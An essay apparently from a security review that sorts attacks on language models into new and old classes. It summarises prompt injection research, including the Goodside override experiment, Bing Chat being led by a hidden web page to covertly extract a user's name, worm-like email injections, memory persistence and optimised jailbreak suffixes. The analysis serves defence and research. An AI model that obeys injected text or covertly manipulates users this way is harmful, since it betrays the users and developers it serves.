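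- **An attacker position:** what the attacker can reach or control.
- **A violated property:** the kind of harm, such as a loss of integrity or privacy.
- **A mechanism:** the weakness that makes the attack work.

An older category covers an attack only if its definition fits without rewording, because a word like "integrity" can be stretched to cover almost any misbehaviour. A new target or greater damage is not enough to make an attack class new.

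### Instructions and data in one channel

In 2022, developers were building services on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. A translation service, for example, would send the model an instruction to translate the following text into French, followed by the user's text. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described an experiment by Riley Goodside in which the user's text was an instruction to ignore the earlier one and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the developer's instruction warned that the text might contain such tricks.

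The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw on 3 May 2022, four months before Willison named the attack, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). In November, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) divided such attacks into goal hijacking, which gives the model a new task, and prompt leaking, which reveals the developer's instructions.

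Direct prompt injection assumes a familiar kind of attacker, one who can query the model. Goal hijacking also fits the older idea of an integrity violation, because the system stops doing its job properly. Any novelty must therefore be in the mechanism.

The spam filters of 2004 did not have this weakness. Suppose the word "pills" adds 3 points to a message's spam score in a linear filter. A spammer can add innocent words worth −3, but no added word can make the filter ignore "pills" or score it differently. If x is the original message, θ is what the attacker adds, and v and u are the filter's weights for each, then

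score = v·x + u·θ

The addition shifts the score by u·θ but leaves v, the filter's treatment of x, unchanged.

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) argued that their attack needs a nonlinear model, such as a deep network, in which one part of the input can change how the model processes another part. They took six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and computed a patterned border for each one. When they placed the border around a small picture of white squares, the network's output label corresponded to the number of squares, with "white shark" meaning three and "ostrich" meaning ten. The networks counted correctly in 97.6 to 99.99% of 100,000 test images.

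Other borders made the networks classify handwritten digits. Adversarial training gave almost no protection, since an adversarially trained network classified digits as accurately as an ordinary one (97.5%). *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) presents the attack as a step beyond adversarial examples.

Adversarial reprogramming is the closest forerunner of prompt injection, and Microsoft's 2019 list of failure modes included it as making a model do something its makers had not intended. But an image classifier has no written instructions to override. Attackers also needed the network's parameters to compute the image border that reprogrammed it, while a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, because developers train language models to follow instructions. The 2019 entry covers the effect of prompt injection but not the mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted text, so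 direct prompt injection narrowly qualifies as an attack class that appeared with large language models.

### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A careless program may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor enters as a username, so an attacker can enter a username that contains another command, such as one that deletes a table. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the username separately so that the database never treats the username as a command.

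Willison hoped for something similar for language models, a parameterised prompt that would keep instructions separate from input. OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, but text in the input field could still override the instructions. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered a parameterised prompt extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

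In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues still describe SQL injection as the result of a similar flaw. That December, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but this adds a distinction that the model itself does not make. Engineers who think of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection may therefore expect a complete fix and not get one.

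David C preferred to compare the model with a "confused deputy", a program that lets people without its special permissions misuse them. Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant cannot approve CVs and is trying to use the model's power to do so. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is behind each request. A language model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following, so he called it "inherently confusable".

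On this view, designers should limit what the model can do instead of trying to block every malicious sentence. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the permissions that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, should not be able to send out private files. But an assistant that loses its tools whenever it reads outside mail can't do much with that mail.

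Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection explains the cause well, and David C agrees that both attacks resemble data being mistaken for instructions. Comparing it to the confused deputy problem is more useful for understanding the damage and the remedy. David C also warns that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, but this prediction is about current language models and might not hold for a different design.

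### Attacks through material the model reads

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that someone else's model will read. The victim is usually the model's user.

The researchers built test applications on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with simulated tools for searching, reading email and storing notes. They also tested Microsoft's search assistant, Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in web pages on their own computers. One page told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but specified none of the steps it then took. When the user mentioned being a journalist, Bing Chat asked whether they wrote under a pen name. After learning the user's name, it urged them to follow a link that contained a code based on the name.

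Bing Chat normally ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but it obeyed the same kind of text from a web page. Instructions hidden in software comments could influence the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, but much less often under the more realistic condition that the comments were part of a larger program. These demonstrations have no measured success rates.

These attackers hold a position that predates large language models, although NIST gives them a capability of their own, "resource control". Spammers had always written text for a system that someone else operated. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) described an attacker who edits a web page so that a question-answering model gives a chosen answer.

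An injected instruction can affect the rest of a conversation and every tool the model controls, whereas a spam message could change only how a trained filter classified that message. Indirect prompt injection therefore passes the test for the same reason as direct prompt injection.

### Are jailbreaks a form of evasion?

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which make a harmful request look harmless, from prompt injections, which make a user's text look like the developer's instructions. People often confuse the two, and a single attack can be both, as when a user overrides a developer's instructions to get a forbidden answer.

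There is a direct line of descent from evasion to some jailbreaks. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues looked for a short string of words, s, that would cause the same error whatever text t it was attached to. They searched for the s that would

minimise the average, over many texts t, of L(y′, f(s + t))

where f is the model, y′ the wrong answer the attacker wants, and L the loss, which is low when the model gives that answer. They used gradients to decide which words to replace. The words "zoning tapping fiennes", placed before positive film reviews, reduced one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another string made the language model GPT-2 produce racist text in response to harmless input, and also worked on a version about three times as large.

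In 2023 Zou and colleagues searched in a similar way for prompt endings that make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. Vassilev and colleagues classify these endings as universal triggers. A chatbot can also be viewed as a classifier that decides which requests to answer and which to refuse. In this view, a successful jailbreak is a false negative, like spam that a filter fails to catch.

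But this comparison fails when the attacker owns the model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers now allow jailbreakers to retrain a model or delete parts of it. In research on image classifiers, this would make the attack trivial, because the attacker could train the network to be inaccurate. A spammer gains nothing by breaking a private copy of a spam filter, but someone who wants forbidden information does gain from breaking a private copy of a language model. The model's answer may also be accurate, in which case the only failure is that it broke the developer's rules.

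Automated attacks on image classifiers found more effective inputs than people did, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still outperform automated methods at jailbreaking language models. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why manual jailbreaks work. Safety training may cover a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training, which is a familiar failure to generalise. Or the model's training to follow instructions may conflict with its training to refuse, a conflict that does not arise in a spam filter.

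NIST's misuse category covers this property. Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said on a Cisco blog that misuse is a goal unique to generative AI. The taxonomy first calls misuse "GenAI-specific" and then only "especially relevant" to generative AI.

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers could use a provider's model for tasks that violate the provider's code of ethics. They also imagined someone reprogramming a predictive model, an online photo service's classifier, to solve the picture puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts. But no earlier taxonomy treated a developer's limits on use as a security property, so jailbreaks count as a new attack class even though some of them use evasion methods.

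Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, is a weaker forerunner. Users made it post messages that Microsoft would not have approved, but those who used its repeat function did not have to get around a restriction. A closer parallel is a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup launched in September 2022 to reply to posts about remote work. According to Willison, users soon made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The bot did not have to learn from its attackers for this to work, because GPT-3 followed instructions in their tweets.

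### Stolen prompts, false summaries and private files

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before a user's messages. Writing one can take considerable expertise, so companies may treat it as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a few fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Providers can check whether an answer repeats the prompt, but nobody has shown rigorously that such checks work.

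System-prompt extraction fits categories that predate large language models. An outsider steals the owner's information by sending queries, as in the model extraction attacks of 2016. BIML's 2020 scheme also had a category for extracting a model's inputs, and a system prompt is an input. The target is new, and extracting it often requires prompt injection.

NIST uses "misaligned outputs" for the results of indirect prompt injections that distort a model's main task. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, hidden instructions made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly or give politically slanted answers. The researchers described the false summaries as an untargeted attack on integrity, a reasonable use of the older term. Errors are harder to count than in a classifier because a summary has no single correct version, but the kind of harm is not new.

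"Compromising connected resources" means using a model to reach private information in other systems. For instance, a malicious email might tell an email assistant to forward the user's messages to the attacker. Most research on privacy attacks was about training data, and these messages need not have been in it. But Huang and colleagues' 2011 definition of a privacy violation was not limited to training data, so it already covers the leaked mail. The attack works through indirect prompt injection and does not qualify as a new class on its own.

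### Hijacking agents

An agent repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step, carries out that step with a software tool, and adds the result to the next prompt. Any web page or file the agent opens may therefore contain an attacker's instructions, and the harm they can do depends on the agent's tools.

Greshake and colleagues showed in simulated applications that injected prompts could spread to other users and persist after a reset. In one test, an email contained instructions for the assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's address book, which made the prompt a computer worm. In another, an injected instruction saved part of itself in the assistant's long-term memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, which reactivated the instruction.

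This second attack is hard to place in the 2006 taxonomy because it has a lasting effect without changing the model's parameters. The closest older case is the face recogniser that updates its own templates. In both attacks, ordinary input corrupts a stored record that the system later relies on. Attackers can also plant false documents in a database that a model uses, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that needs only one document. These attacks combine prompt injection with older ideas, so they do not need a separate class.

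The best evidence from 2026 is more about agents' permissions than attackers' success rates. OWASP's expert judgments match its incident records on excessive agency. This supports David C's advice to restrict a model's tools, but it does not show how often an injected instruction takes control of an agent.

In a 2026 conference paper, Rando and colleagues explain why that is hard to measure. The attacker's goal is often clear, since a tester can check whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. But many studies simulate the agent's surroundings and use another language model to judge the outcome. More rigorous tests such as AgentDojo check what the agent did, but they also use simulated surroundings, and adding tasks is resource-intensive. Companies also keep changing their systems, so outsiders can't be sure that two tests were run on the same system.

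Existing tests may also underestimate the danger. Most attackers still use handwritten instructions, which often work, and an attacker who cannot see an agent's intermediate steps has trouble improving them. A defence that stops today's handwritten attacks may fail against better ones.

### Continuity and the definition of failure

In his 2025 lecture, Biggio presented jailbreaks as part of the same history as altered road signs and glasses that fool face recognition. His group has developed a jailbreaking method that uses optimisation, as its 2013 attacks on malware detectors did. On this view, researchers can apply earlier lessons about attacker knowledge and adaptive attacks directly to language models.

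Rando and colleagues accept the shared history but argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small enough change makes the network give the wrong class, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge harm, and many of these models classify any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judging model can score almost perfectly without being secure.

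They also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because an image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including several answers that each look harmless on their own. They concede that newer models resist typical attacks better, but add that these models have hardly improved against the worst ones.

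Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrower problems with exact rules, like the norm bounds once used for image perturbations. That would make results comparable, but defences could again do well under rules that no real attacker has to follow, a weakness Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018.

This argument is mostly about measurement, so it does not decide which classes are new. It also applies to membership inference, an older attack that is harder to define when a model may know a novel's plot from reviews alone. By contrast, an injection that makes an agent send an email is a new kind of attack, but its result is easy to recognise. The two positions are compatible, since Biggio himself called the security of language models "ill-defined". Many methods carried over to language models without the standard for judging them.

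| Candidate | New class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Yes, by mechanism | Untrusted text can override the developer's instructions because both arrive in the same channel; reprogramming had a similar effect in 2018, but with no instructions to override |
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes, by mechanism | It exploits the same weakness; the attacker's position is as old as spam |
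| Jailbreaks | Yes, by property | They break the developer's limits on use, even on the attacker's own copy; some use the methods of evasion |
| System-prompt extraction | No | It steals the owner's information through queries, as model extraction does |
| Misaligned outputs | No | They are integrity violations that are harder to measure |
| Compromise of connected resources | No | The 2011 definition of privacy covers the harm, and prompt injection is the mechanism |
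| Hijacked agents, including prompts that spread or persist | No | They are prompt injections made more harmful by tools and memory |
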